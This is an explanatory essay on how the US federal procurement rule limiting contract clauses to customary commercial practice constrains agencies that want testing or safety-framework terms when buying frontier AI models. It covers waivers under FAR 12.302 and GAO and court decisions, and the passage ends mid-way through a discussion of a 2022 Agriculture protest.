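# The customary commercial practice limit on adding clauses to US federal contracts for commercial AI

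## The federal commercial contract and its standard clauses

The customary commercial practice limit restricts the terms a US federal agency can write into a contract for something that private customers also buy. Congress established the principle in the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994. As far as practicable, such a contract should contain only clauses that are needed to carry out statutes and executive orders or that match how buyers and sellers in that market usually do business. The detailed rules are in Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most purchases by US executive agencies.

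Federal agencies now buy frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems on the market, under the same rules as office software. The government might seek contract terms that let it test these models or that hold their developers to a policy on severe risks. The customary commercial practice limit determines whether it can add such terms and whose approval it needs. That limit is hard to understand without knowing what a federal commercial contract already contains.

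### How an agency buys a commercial product

A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and change contracts for the government, handles each federal purchase. The officer issues a solicitation, which describes what the agency needs and lists the terms that will apply, then chooses among the sellers who respond and awards a contract. Standard terms that govern sellers while they compete are called provisions, and those that bind the parties once they have a contract are called clauses.

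Two versions of Part 12 now exist. The FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the FAR, began rewriting the whole regulation in 2025 and posted model text part by part. Agencies put that text into force through class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the FAR across a category of contracts. Virtually all agencies had done so by September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The Council published its formal proposal for Part 12 on September 18, 2026 and took comments until October 19. The codified FAR's *Part 12* still had its old headings in June 2026. So a contracting officer who buys an AI model today works from the model text, *FAR Overhaul*, while the official code still contains the older rules.

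Part 12 covers commercial products and commercial services. The Federal Register (2021) sets out the full definitions, which are broad. A commercial product is of a type that the public or private organizations customarily use, and it must have been sold, leased or licensed to the public, or offered on those terms. A product that evolved from a commercial one also counts before it reaches the market if it will be there in time for delivery, so a successor model a few weeks from launch could qualify. Minor modifications for federal use do not disqualify a product. Commercial services include those that firms sell competitively, in substantial quantities, at catalog or market prices and on standard commercial terms. Whether access to a model on its developer's servers is a product or a service is debatable, but Part 12 applies either way.

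Agencies have little choice about using these rules. Under *FAR Overhaul*, an agency must buy commercial products or services when it determines that they can meet its needs. It cannot commission a custom model on its own terms just because it finds the commercial terms inadequate. Where Part 12 conflicts with another part of the FAR, Part 12 takes precedence.

How the parties reach a contract depends on its size. For purchases up to $9 million, the contracting officer asks for quotations and then issues a purchase order. The purchase order, rather than the quotation, is the legal offer, and the seller accepts it in writing or by substantially performing the work. Above $9 million, the officer normally asks for proposals and follows the more formal procedures elsewhere in the FAR. Either way, the seller sees the clauses before it commits. A developer that dislikes a clause can decline to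 bid, and a contracting officer has to take that into account when drafting an unusual term.

Agencies also publish supplements to the FAR with their own clauses. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, has the GSAR, and the Defense Department has the DFARS. GSA's supplement matters beyond GSA because the agency runs the Multiple Award Schedule (the Schedule), a set of standing contracts from which agencies across the government order commercial goods and services. Under the model text, an agency that can meet its need from a priority source such as the Schedule must buy there before running its own competition. In September 2026, the FAR Council proposed moving the Schedule's ordering rules from the FAR to GSA's supplement, and GSA issued a matching proposal four days later.

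GSA's agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example of this commercial logic. Wilkinson (2026) reported on October 27 in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that federal agencies would get 40 percent off Claude and pay by the token (the small unit of text developers use to meter usage), with no minimum purchase. OneGov is GSA's program of government-wide deals with technology companies. The previous Anthropic deal had offered Claude for Government at $1 per user. OpenAI had moved its OneGov deal to usage-based pricing a month before, and Google was still offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency.

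The government followed private companies in shifting from paying per seat to paying for use. It is not clear that the government gained from this, as Wilkinson cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that usage-based pricing makes costs hard to predict. Customary commercial terms can favor the seller over the buyer, and a federal buyer that adopts the market's terms accepts those as well.

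### Why Congress preferred commercial terms

Before 1994, a relatively simple contract for a commercial item could carry 50 or more prescribed clauses, according to the Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018). Agencies included them because of the contract's dollar value or some other criterion unrelated to the product. The panel, an independent body that Congress created to review defense buying, attributed the harm to the clauses' combined burden rather than to any single clause. Companies had to build or alter business systems to comply. Some stayed out of the federal market, others set up separate units to serve it, and firms that sold to both government and private customers spread the cost of compliance across both.

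The panel distinguishes the government's role as a buyer from its role as a sovereign. As a buyer, the government wants terms on matters such as acceptance, invoicing and title, much as a company would. As a sovereign, it uses the contract to promote public policies, and those terms often concern the contractor's business practices more than what it sells. In an AI contract, a term about whether the delivered model works looks like a buyer's term, while one about how the developer governs risk across its whole business looks much more like a sovereign's, even if the agency has a sound practical reason to want it.

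In the 1994 Act, Congress required the FAR to list the clauses for commercial contracts and, "to the maximum extent practicable", to include only those that were required by a law or executive order or were consistent with "standard commercial practice". The FAR used "customary" instead of "standard", and "customary" has remained the usual term. The qualifier about practicability has mattered at least as much as the change of wording, because it makes the limit closer to a strong instruction than a prohibition.

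The Act also tried to keep requirements from building up again. A procurement law enacted after October 13, 1994 does not apply to commercial contracts unless it provides for criminal or civil penalties, it expressly refers to this exemption and overrides it, or the FAR Council determines in writing that exempting commercial contracts would not be in the government's best interests.

### The general terms in 52.212-4

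A drafting team put the Act into practice with a final rule that took effect on October 1, 1995. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Commercial Items* (1995) explains how the team wrote the main clause, FAR 52.212-4. The team covered the "core" areas that earlier studies had found in commercial contracts and set terms it believed were consistent with customary commercial practice. It made that judgment three decades ago, about commerce as a whole. Because no one checked each paragraph against each market, contracting officers may tailor most of the clause, meaning change its wording for a particular purchase. The codified FAR's *Unique Requirements Regarding Terms and Conditions for Commercial Products and Commercial Services* gives them guidance on tailoring paragraphs that do not reflect the custom of a given market.

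The codified clause, FAR's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), runs from paragraph (a) to paragraph (v), and much of it would be familiar to a commercial lawyer. The contractor tenders goods or services that conform to the contract, and the government may inspect them. Title passes on acceptance. Risk of loss passes on delivery to the carrier or at the destination, depending on the shipping terms. The government pays under the Prompt Payment Act, the contractor returns any overpayment it discovers, and the price includes taxes. The contractor is not liable for delays beyond its reasonable control, including delays the government causes.

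**Warranty and liability.** The contractor warrants that what it delivers is merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. It also indemnifies the government against claims that the product infringes a patent, trademark or copyright. It is not liable for consequential damages, the knock-on losses from a defect in accepted items, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. Under this limit, an agency that acts on a model's bad output would normally bear the resulting loss.

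**Termination.** The government may end the contract at any time for its own convenience. A contractor that has done 40 percent of the work then receives 40 percent of the price, plus reasonable charges it can show resulted from the termination. The government may also terminate for cause if the contractor defaults, breaks any term of the contract, or fails on request to give adequate assurance that it will perform. If the government turns out to have lacked cause, the termination counts as one for convenience. Because breaking any term is a ground for termination, the government may terminate for breach of a safety commitment in the contract even if the clause carries no penalty of its own.

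**Disputes and compliance with law.** The Contract Disputes statute governs disputes, and the contractor must keep performing until they are resolved. The contractor must also obey all federal, state and local laws and executive orders that apply to its performance. A new statute that applies to the work can therefore bind the contractor mid-contract without an added clause.

**Unauthorized obligations.** Software licenses often require the customer to indemnify the seller, a customary commercial term that a federal agency usually cannot accept. An open-ended promise to pay would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars agencies from committing money that Congress has not provided. The unauthorized obligations clause makes any such license term unenforceable against the government, even when an employee clicks "I agree".

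Clause 52.212-4 sets the order of precedence when parts of the contract conflict: (1) the list of goods and services being bought; (2) the paragraphs of 52.212-4 tied closely to law; (3) clause 52.212-5; (4) addenda, including the seller's software license; (5) solicitation provisions; (6) the remaining paragraphs of 52.212-4, including the standard warranty; (7) the standard form on which the parties sign; (8) other attachments; and (9) the specification. A developer's license therefore outranks the standard warranty where the two conflict. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), which applies to the agency's own contracts, replaces the paragraphs on precedence and unauthorized obligations and part of the one on invoices, and adds a paragraph (w).

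The contracting officer may not tailor every paragraph. Under *FAR Overhaul*, seven implement statute and stay as they are:

- Assignments, which confines the contractor to assigning its right to payment, and only to a bank or other financing institution.
- Disputes.
- Payment.
- Invoice.
- Compliance with laws unique to government contracts, such as the rules on kickbacks, lobbying with federal funds and flying on American carriers.
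- Unauthorized obligations.
- Comptroller General examination of records, which concerns the head of the Government Accountability Office. The contracting officer removes this paragraph if the agency head has waived the requirement.

In 1995 the drafters put the last item, the Comptroller General's access to records, in 52.212-5. The overhaul moved it into 52.212-4, which changed some of the paragraph letters. The protected list does not include the paragraphs on changes, termination, warranty and precedence. A buyer would most want to adjust those paragraphs for an AI model, and the FAR allows them to be tailored to reflect customary commercial practice.

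### The clauses that carry out statutes and executive orders

The 1995 drafters put the terms that apply because the buyer is the government in a separate clause, 52.212-5. This clause was a checklist of other clauses. Some applied to every commercial contract, and the contracting officer indicated which of the others fitted the purchase. The Federal Register notice describes the list as the minimum number of clauses needed to implement statutes and executive orders.

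By January 2025 the checklist included clauses on convict labor, human trafficking, ozone-depleting substances, American-flag shipping and food donation, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Rolling Back Clauses in Commercial Item Contracts* (2025). It also included two technology bans that applied to every commercial contract, one on products from the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab and one on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. Congress enacted both bans by statute because it was worried about these technologies, without regard to what private buyers do.

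SmallGovCon's *FAR 2.0 Update* reports that the FAR Council's overhaul removed the checklist, 52.212-5, along with 52.212-3, a similar master provision that gathered sellers' representations and certifications. Most of the references in the two were no longer required, and the Council kept the rest by other means. It listed the remaining clauses in a table at 12.205(b)(2) of the model text, and a contracting officer includes each clause whose conditions the purchase meets. On October 28, 2025, the Council issued a consolidated text of the clauses, which it announced in *FAR Overhaul Model Deviation Text Updates for Parts 2 and 52* (2025).

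The table labels the source of each clause as "Statute", "E.O." (executive order) or "Other". It has 81 rows, or 63 without alternate versions of the same clause. Fifty of those 63 are labeled "Statute", seven "E.O." and six "Other". No clause title in the table mentions artificial intelligence.

The six "Other" clauses are worth reading by name:

| Clause | Subject |
|---|---|
| 52.204-9 | Personal identity verification of contractor personnel |
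| 52.204-91 | Contractor identification |
| 52.222-51 | Exemption from service contract labor standards for maintaining, calibrating or repairing certain equipment |
| 52.222-53 | Exemption from the same standards for certain services |
| 52.225-19 | Contractor personnel in operational areas or supporting diplomatic missions abroad |
| 52.240-92 | Security requirements |

The FAR Council's labels indicate that these six clauses do not come from a statute or an executive order. It would also be hard to show that private buyers customarily insist on terms such as those for staff who support a diplomatic mission. The clauses were listed because the people who write the FAR thought the government needed them. The 1994 Act gave only two grounds for listing a clause, so the words "to the maximum extent practicable" presumably permit these. They are a weak precedent for an AI clause, since none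 of them concerns how a product behaves or how its maker develops it. The label also matters in practice, because an agency may waive or tailor a listed clause only if the clause does not implement a statute or executive order.

Executive orders can change the list quickly. In April 2026 the Council created clause 52.222-90, on what it calls "DEI discrimination" by federal contractors, and the table labels it "E.O." On April 20, GSA signed instructions telling its own buyers to start amending open solicitations a week later, except for its government-wide contracts (GSA, 2026). The Council also added the clause to the list that commercial subcontractors must accept. None of these steps depended on whether private companies write such terms into their contracts.

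### How the list has grown

The Section 809 Panel counted 57 government-unique clauses applicable to commercial contracts in 1995 and 165 in 2017. These totals combine the FAR and the defense supplement. The supplement's clauses rose from 23 to 85, which was most of the increase. All 57 of the 1995 clauses came from statute. Of the 165 in 2017, the panel traced 122 to statute, 20 to executive orders and 23 to agency-level policy.

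The Coalition for Government Procurement has published a newer count that covers only the FAR. The coalition represents contractors and wants the list cut, but it prints both lists in full, so readers can check the count. It has also counted the defense supplement separately. Its starting figure for the supplement is far below the panel's, presumably because the two counted different things.

| Scope | Earlier count | Later count | Counted by |
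|---|---|---|---|
| FAR and defense supplement | 57 (1995) | 165 (2017) | Section 809 Panel |
| FAR only | 28 (1995) | 99 (January 2025) | Coalition for Government Procurement |
| Defense supplement only | 3 (1996) | 110 (January 2025) | Coalition for Government Procurement |
| FAR clauses passed down to commercial subcontractors | 4 (1995) | 27 (January 2025) | Coalition for Government Procurement |

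No single contract contains all of these. Of the 99 FAR terms in the coalition's 2025 count, 26 applied to every commercial contract and 73 applied only in certain circumstances.

The overhaul has reversed some of this three-decade growth. SmallGovCon reports that it cut more than 40 clauses and provisions. The coalition's count of 99 included solicitation provisions, which the model text lists in a separate table from its 63 clauses, so the comparable new total is somewhere in the eighties.

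The list grew this much even though the Act was designed to prevent it. The panel checked each of the 80 FAR clauses in force in January 2017 against the Act's conditions for applying a later law to commercial contracts. None rested on a statute that carried criminal or civil penalties or expressly overrode the exemption. The FAR Council had made the required written determination for 14, and the other 66 met none of the conditions. In the defense supplement, 71 of 85 clauses met none of the conditions.

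These figures somewhat overstate the breach, because the conditions apply only to laws enacted after October 1994 and some of the 66 clauses implement older measures, such as the Buy American rules. But the panel was right that the officials who write procurement rules have often added clauses without following the steps Congress prescribed, and Congress has not stopped them. The panel recommended removing 109 clauses from the lists, and more than six years later the Coalition for Government Procurement could point to only modest changes. The limit has restrained individual contracting officers, who need permission to depart from the lists, much more than it has restrained the officials who write them.

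### Changing the contract after signature

Paragraph (c) of 52.212-4 allows changes to the contract's terms "only by written agreement of the parties," so the contracting officer cannot change them without the seller's consent. In many other federal contracts, the standard changes clause lets the contracting officer order certain changes alone and settle the price afterwards.

Before award, the government controls the solicitation and can amend it, as GSA's buyers did with the new clause in April 2026. After award, the government needs the seller's signature to add a clause, even if every official in the agency has approved it. A developer that has already agreed to sell a model can therefore refuse a testing clause proposed partway through the contract, and continue to perform and be paid under the terms it signed.

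The agency still has some leverage at that point. It can terminate for convenience, although that means giving up a product its staff may depend on. Where the deal has no minimum purchase, as with GSA's October agreement for Claude, agencies can also buy less. The best opportunity probably comes when a deal expires, because both sides then have to agree on terms. GSA and Anthropic, for example, had already extended their first agreement to the end of October 2026 when they negotiated its replacement.

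Paragraph (c) can be tailored, since it is not among the seven protected paragraphs. In principle, the parties could agree at the start that the government may add certain terms later. But that would change a standard clause, so it would have to pass the same test of customary practice as any other change.

### Six sample clauses

The six hypothetical clauses below are examples of what an agency might try to add. The T clauses concern access for testing, and each would require more sensitive access than the one before. The F clauses concern a safety framework, which is a developer's policy for managing severe risks from its models, and each builds on the one before.

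- **T1:** The developer lets the government, or an evaluator the government names, test the model it delivers under the contract.
- **T2:** The developer lets those testers examine a new model before it releases the model.
- **T3:** The developer gives the testers a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or its internal documentation.
- **F1:** The developer maintains a published safety framework.
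- **F2:** The developer does what F1 requires and also notifies the government of changes to the framework and of safety incidents.
- **F3:** The developer does what F2 requires and also certifies that it complies with the framework, or submits to an outside audit.

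## The waiver rule in FAR 12.302 before the 2025 rewrite

Before the overhaul, FAR 12.302 required a contracting officer to get a waiver to add a term that private buyers did not use. The waiver was a written approval, normally from a more senior official in the same agency. The rule remains in the codified FAR, but section 12.205 of the model text, *FAR Overhaul*, treats added clauses differently. The old rule still matters because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides many protests against federal solicitations and awards, developed its tests of customary practice while applying it.

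### What Congress asked for

The limit from the 1994 Act is now in section 3307 of title 41, the U.S. Code's *Preference for commercial products and commercial services*. Four paragraphs of subsection (e)(2) deal with clauses:

- Under paragraph (B), the FAR must keep its clause list, to the maximum extent practicable, to clauses based on law, executive orders or standard commercial practice.
- Under paragraph (C), the government may not make a prime contractor, the firm that signs with the agency, pass any other kind of clause down to subcontractors, suppliers or affiliates that furnish commercial products or services.
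- Under paragraph (D), an agency may use only the listed clauses in a commercial contract, again to the maximum extent practicable.
- Under paragraph (E), the FAR must provide standards and procedures for waiving listed clauses, other than those that law requires.

The waiver in paragraph (E) lets an agency ask to leave out a listed clause it finds unsuitable. Congress did not provide a waiver for adding a clause. The only basis for additions is the phrase "to the maximum extent practicable", and the statute neither defines what is practicable nor names an official to decide.

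### Where the FAR departed from the statute

In section 3307, Congress used two grounds, law and commercial practice, to control which clauses went on the list, and then limited contracts to the clauses on the list. The FAR's *12.301 Solicitation provisions and contract clauses for the acquisition of commercial products* cited section 3307, but its paragraph (a) applied the two grounds directly to the contract. The regulation was looser than the statute on this point, because it allowed a clause that was on no list if the clause was consistent with customary commercial practice.

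The next section, *12.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*, explains why the drafters wanted that flexibility. The government buys a broad range of commercial products and services, practices vary between markets, and the government is a bigger customer in some than in others. Under 12.302(a), a contracting officer who had done appropriate market research could therefore adapt the general terms in 52.212-4 and the standard instructions to sellers. Under 12.301(e), the officer could also add other FAR clauses, such as those for options to extend a contract, within the limits of 12.302.

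Under paragraph (b) of 12.302, contracting officers could not change seven paragraphs of 52.212-4, even with a waiver. The list matched the one in the model text, except that it included the contractor's general duty to obey applicable law and left out the Comptroller General's access to records.

Paragraph (c) was stricter than the statute. It barred the contracting officer from tailoring any clause, or adding any term or condition, in a way that was inconsistent with customary commercial practice for the item, unless the agency approved a waiver. It omitted the statute's qualifier about practicability, so an officer who thought it impracticable to keep to market terms still had to make a written case and get a signature. The bar also covered "terms or conditions", which is broader than the statute's "contract clauses".

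So the FAR Council adapted a waiver that Congress had designed for dropping standard clauses into one for adding unusual terms. Paragraph (D) restricts additions only as far as practicable, and someone has to decide when that point has been reached. A procedure for deciding it in writing seems a fair way to implement the qualifier. A developer could argue that waivers for added terms were unlawful in themselves, because Congress knew how to write a waiver and, in paragraph (E), wrote one only for listed clauses, but I would not expect that argument to get far.

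### What a waiver request had to contain

The process began with market research, which section 3307(d) requires before an agency writes new specifications and before it solicits offers above the simplified acquisition threshold, the dollar limit below which lighter procedures apply. Part 10 of the FAR, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists the topics this research should cover. They include the customary practices under which sellers make commercial sales, such as warranty, buyer financing, discounts and contract type, and how sellers customarily modify or tailor a product for a customer, and at what cost.

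Congress also said that an agency should not require potential sources to submit more information than the minimum it needs to decide whether commercial products can meet its requirements. In the AI market, the best evidence of customary practice is in private contracts. An agency can ask a developer what terms it has agreed with a bank, but it has little power to make the developer answer.

With the research done, the contracting officer wrote the request. FAR 12.302(c) required three things in it:

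1. A description of the customary commercial practice in the marketplace.
2. Support for the need to include a term inconsistent with that practice.
3. A determination that using the customary practice is inconsistent with the needs of the government.

The second and third items overlap but are different tests. An agency might show that an unusual term would be useful without showing that the customary one would be inadequate.

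The officer then sent the request to the agency's chosen approver. The request could cover one contract or a class of contracts, but in either case only "for that specific item". After approval, the officer put the new term in an addendum to the solicitation and contract, where every competitor could see it.

A food-supply waiver from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the military, shows how much support a request might contain. Wifcon's *FAR 12.302*, a collection of excerpts from GAO decisions, describes the waiver, which covered a class of contracts and which GAO upheld. The agency wanted to change several customary terms:

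- **Contract changes.** Commercial buyers and sellers usually agree on changes together. The agency wanted to change delivery and shipment requirements on its own, because it had to feed military customers every day and their needs could shift.
- **Price adjustment.** Commercial contracts often adjust prices for inflation. The agency wanted a narrower clause, because it did not think a single index could track food prices in a changing market.
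- **Rebates and discounts.** Manufacturers customarily give distributors rebates and allowances. The agency wanted to restrict these to avoid excessive charges passed along the supply chain, and it wanted a warranty that it would pay no more than commercial customers.

To support the waiver, the agency cited several fraud indictments over food contracts outside the continental United States and an inspector general's report that had found poor oversight of food vendors' costs in Afghanistan. This is decent evidence, though not an elaborate study. The agency named a practice, explained why it caused trouble in this kind of contract, and pointed to cases where things had gone wrong.

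### Who could approve a waiver

The FAR let each agency choose the approver. Most agencies named one in their supplements, in a section that usually had the same title as the FAR's. The Defense Department's is *212.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*. The corresponding sections are *2912.302* at Labor, *412.302* at Agriculture, *3412.302* at Education, *2812.302* at Justice and *512.302* at GSA. State's rule is in *Subpart 612.3* and Energy's is in *Part 912*. The older Veterans Affairs rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations at *812.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses*. Another supplement has a section with the same number as the FAR's, *12.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial products*, which delegates approval to one level above the contracting officer.

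The most common approver was the head of the contracting activity, the senior official over a buying office.

| Agency | Approver for one contract | Approver for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Head of the contracting activity | Head of the contracting activity |
| State | Head of the contracting activity | Head of the contracting activity |
| Labor | Head of the contracting activity | Head of the contracting activity |
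| Agriculture | Head of the contracting activity | Head of the contracting activity |
| Education | Head of the contracting activity | Head of the contracting activity |
| Justice | Head of the contracting activity, or a designee of sufficient rank | Senior procurement executive |
| Energy | Local procurement manager, or that manager's appointee | Local procurement manager, or that manager's appointee |
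| Veterans Affairs (before 2020) | Chief, Acquisition Assistance Division | Chief, Acquisition Program Management Division |
| GSA | Contracting officer's supervisor | Contracting director |
| Supplement with delegated approval | One level above the contracting officer | One level above the contracting officer |

Some agencies changed who could approve a waiver. In 1997, the Department of Energy's *Part 912. Acquisition of Commercial Items* gave the decision to the contracting officer, so the official who wanted the term could also authorize it. The department later moved the decision to the local procurement manager. At Veterans Affairs, an older version of *48 C.F.R. Part 812* gave it to the contracting officer's next higher supervisor.

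Veterans Affairs then removed its rule from the published regulation. Its *Revise and Streamline VA Acquisition Regulation To Adhere to Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2018) proposed the removal because the section dealt with internal procedures. The final rule, *VA Acquisition Regulation* (2020), removed the section as part of a broader move of internal procedures into an acquisition manual. Commerce also uses an internal manual to designate the approver, under its *1312.302 Tailoring of provisions and clauses for the acquisition of commercial items*.

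### How hard a waiver was to get

The approver's rank did little to restrict waivers. GSA told its buyers that FAR 12.302(c) "severely limits" unusual terms, but in the same section let a contracting officer's supervisor approve them. Even where the head of the contracting activity decided, that official ran the buying office that wanted the term. None of the rules in the table required approval from outside the agency. The supplement with delegated approval did more to encourage changes. It required contracting officers to tailor the standard terms as necessary to meet the government's needs, and it excused them from extra market research on terms they could reasonably presume both markets used, such as shipping instructions for extreme climates.

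The FAR was stricter about clauses that an agency wanted to require across its purchases. Under FAR 12.301(f), an agency could require additional clauses only as necessary to reflect statutes unique to it, or with approval from its senior procurement executive or its representative on the FAR Council. Neither official could delegate that decision. A class waiver at GSA needed only a contracting director's approval. Each class waiver covered one specific item, but an office that bought a single kind of product could use one to get much of what it wanted.

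The paperwork was probably the greater deterrent. To request a waiver, the contracting officer had to state in writing that the term was not customary, which conceded half of a protester's argument. An officer who believed the term was customary, or hoped to show that it was, had good reason not to request one. In a dispute over trash collection, for example, the Army argued that its pricing method was customary and had no waiver in case that argument failed.

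The number of waivers agencies granted is much harder to establish. Neither FAR 12.302 nor any of the agency rules in the table required agencies to publish waivers or report a total. Agriculture and Education told officers to keep the approved waiver in the contract file, where outsiders would not normally see it. No count of requests, approvals or refusals has turned up, and the waivers that surface in protests are a poor sample because they include only those a competitor chose to challenge. The approval rules suggest that waivers were easy to authorize, but they do not show how often officers requested them.

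### A waiver file for clause T2

Suppose an agency buys hosted access to a frontier model under the old rule and uses the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own computer systems. The agency wants to add clause T2, on testing new models before release. The draft below assumes that market research found no private customer with a contractual right to such testing. If the research had found that such rights were common, the agency would not need a waiver.

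| Part of the file | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Hosted access to one developer's frontier models, including successors that the developer supplies during the contract |
| Market research | Developers' published terms; interviews with large private customers that use models for security work; any agreements they are willing to share; developers' written answers about early access |
| Customary practice | Customers test a model once they have access to it. Some receive early access at the developer's invitation, but none has a right to it |
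| Proposed term | The developer gives the agency's testers access to each successor model 14 days before release, under agreed security and confidentiality rules |
| Need | Attackers may gain access to a new model on the day of release. The agency needs time to find and repair weaknesses that the model could expose |
| Alternatives | Testing after release gives no head start. Voluntary early access may not be available when the agency needs it |
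| Determination | Access on the release date is inconsistent with the government's need to protect these systems before attackers can use the same model |
| Scope and approval | One contract; signature of the official named in the agency's supplement |

The entry on need is the one most likely to fail. Many agencies would want T2 for the simpler reason that a new model may behave differently, and staff should not rely on it until someone has checked it. But an agency could test the model after release and keep using the old version in the meantime. If the developer customarily offers a few months of overlap between versions, that practice meets the need, and the determination in the last step would be wrong.

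A safety agency might instead argue that the public is at risk from the moment of release. Only testing before release addresses that risk, so this argument meets the standard that the simpler one fails. But it is only weakly connected to the purchase, because the danger would exist whether or not the agency bought the model. FAR 12.302(c) helps the agency somewhat, since it refers to the needs of "the Government" and not just the buying office. Still, the food waiver tied each unusual term to problems in performing or pricing the contracts it covered. The security example is stronger because the agency needs early access for the same work it is buying the model for.

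A waiver applied to the specific item, which also limits how far T2 could reach. The draft therefore covers only successors that the developer will supply under the contract. A clause requiring access to every model the developer builds, including ones the agency will never use, would be difficult to fit within such a waiver.

Two other rules in Part 12 could cause trouble even with an approved waiver. Under FAR 12.208, the government relies on the contractor's quality assurance instead of inspecting and testing commercial products itself before delivery, unless the market customarily allows inspection during production. For commercial services, the government relies on the contractor to do all the testing needed before delivery to show that the service conforms to the contract, with no exception for market custom. A waiver under 12.302(c) excuses a departure from customary practice but does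 not clearly excuse a departure from 12.208. The draft reduces this risk by using the early access to protect the agency's systems, not to decide whether the model meets the contract's requirements. An agency that wanted T2 for acceptance testing should probably have sought a formal deviation from 12.208 as well.

The other rule is FAR 12.212, under which sellers of commercial software generally do not have to supply technical information that they do not customarily provide to the public. The T2 draft therefore covers access to run tests but not internal documentation, which falls under clause T3.

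Who signed the contract would also matter. A reseller could not provide access to an unreleased model unless the developer agreed, and requiring the reseller to impose T2 on the developer would run into the statute's separate limit on clauses for subcontractors and suppliers. A direct contract with the developer avoids that problem.

Finally, the agency would have to choose between a waiver for one contract and a waiver for a class of contracts. A class waiver would spare each contracting officer from repeating the research, but its description of customary practice would have to be accurate for every developer it covered. That description could also go out of date quickly if developers began to offer early testing to large customers. FAR 12.302 set no expiry date for class waivers, so a careful approver would have added one.

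## How GAO and the courts decide what is customary

Under the old rule, an agency needed no waiver for a term that private buyers already used. In most disputes, therefore, a seller argued that a term was not customary, and GAO or a court decided whether the agency had done enough to show that it was.

A seller starts such a dispute by filing a protest, a formal challenge to a solicitation or an award. The seller can file with GAO, which denies the protest or sustains it and recommends a remedy. It can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the loser there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. GAO has worked out most of the details of what counts as customary. The Federal Circuit's main contribution was to settle that the limit covers orders under the Schedule.

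### CGI Federal and orders under the Schedule

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services pays contractors a contingency fee to find payments that Medicare should not have made. Under its 2008 contracts, a contractor could invoice the agency once it had collected the overpayment from the medical provider, typically 41 days after demanding it. In 2014 the agency asked for quotes on new orders that would make the contractor wait until the provider's challenge had passed the second of five levels of appeal, usually 120 to 420 days after the demand. Recovery auditors customarily receive payment within 60 days of identifying an overpayment, according to Mondaq's *Court of Federal Claims Limits Applicability of Commercial Requirements*.

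Five contractors bid on those terms. CGI Federal protested to GAO instead and lost. It then asked the Court of Federal Claims (2014) to block the awards and order the agency to revise its terms, and lost again. The trial court agreed that the payment terms were not customary, but it thought Part 12 governed only the standing Schedule contracts, not the orders that agencies place under them.

Moore (2015), writing for the Federal Circuit in *CGI Federal Inc. v. United States*, rejected that distinction. The FAR defines a solicitation to include a request for quotations and a contract to include an order, so the ban on unusual terms covered both. The Schedule's own rules did not mention Part 12, but Part 12 would have prevailed over them in any conflict. The court held that the payment terms violated Part 12 and sent the case back to the trial court.

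An agency buying AI therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting its testing clause in an order instead of the Schedule contract. The decision is much less useful for deciding what counts as customary, because neither side disputed on appeal that the payment terms were unusual.

### What market research has to show

GAO set out its approach in 1999, in a protest by the food distributor Smelkinson Sysco. The Defense Logistics Agency was buying full-service food distribution and wanted the distributor to disclose its profit and freight costs when food moved between parts of the same organization. Smelkinson argued, with a sworn statement from one of its vice presidents, that nobody in the industry disclosed this. The agency replied that industry representatives had not objected to the clause. In the excerpt Wifcon reproduces, GAO refused to accept silence as a substitute for market research.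 The agency had also acknowledged that disclosing such costs was not customary.

GAO sustained the protest and gave the agency two options, which are summarized in GAO's *Protest of DLA Solicitation for Food Services* (1999). The agency could remove the terms and ask for new proposals, or it could keep them if it confirmed through research that they were customary or obtained a waiver. GAO also recommended that the agency reimburse Smelkinson's protest costs. In later decisions in favor of protesters, GAO has recommended much the same thing.

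A larger dispute in 2012 shows how specific the research has to be. GSA wanted a government-wide arrangement for mobile phones and service, worth an estimated $1.6 billion over five years. Verizon Wireless objected to four terms:

- **Price maintenance.** If Verizon offered a comparable service to any of a wide range of government bodies for at least 10 percent less, it would have to give everyone under the agreement the lower price. This applied even if the cheaper offer came with different terms, and even if nobody accepted it.
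- **Sales leakage.** Verizon would have to audit agencies' purchases under other contracts, treat them as purchases under this one, and steer the buyers toward it.
- **International roaming.** Verizon would have to let users switch it off at no extra charge.
- **Pooling.** Verizon would have to credit one user's unused minutes to others in the same agency or billing account before charging for overages.

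GSA relied mainly on a declaration from its program manager. He cited contracts with state governments and other agencies, and his own experience in the wireless industry, but he did not give the wording of the supposedly similar clauses. GAO could compare one of them, a pricing clause in Verizon's agreement with the Air Force, and found it materially different. The Air Force clause compared Verizon's prices only with those for customers buying on a similar scale and on the same terms. On roaming, GSA asserted that three other carriers met the requirement but did not show that they offered it to ordinary commercial customers. GSA twice declined to defend the pooling clause on its merits, and GAO treated that as a concession.

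In *Verizon Wireless* (2012), GAO sustained the protest on all four terms. The comparison with the Air Force clause matters most for AI because it shows that a general resemblance is not enough. An agency that wants clause T2 would therefore need examples of customers with a right to test models before release. Evidence that banks test models they already use would support T1 at most.

GSA had also obtained a deviation from its own supplement so that it could use the pricing clause. It did not argue that this deviation was a waiver under FAR 12.302(c), and GAO did not decide whether one approval could serve as both a deviation and a waiver.

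Agencies can also do a lot of research but ask the wrong question. In 2022 the Department of Agriculture sought companies to manage defaulted rural home loans across the country. It proposed to pay a flat monthly fee for maintaining each property and to let contractors invoice for a foreclosure only after the government had clear title. Orlans, a law firm, argued that the industry charged for each maintenance task separately and billed foreclosures at milestones, and that companies also customarily charged a monthly management fee, which the solicitation did not provide for.

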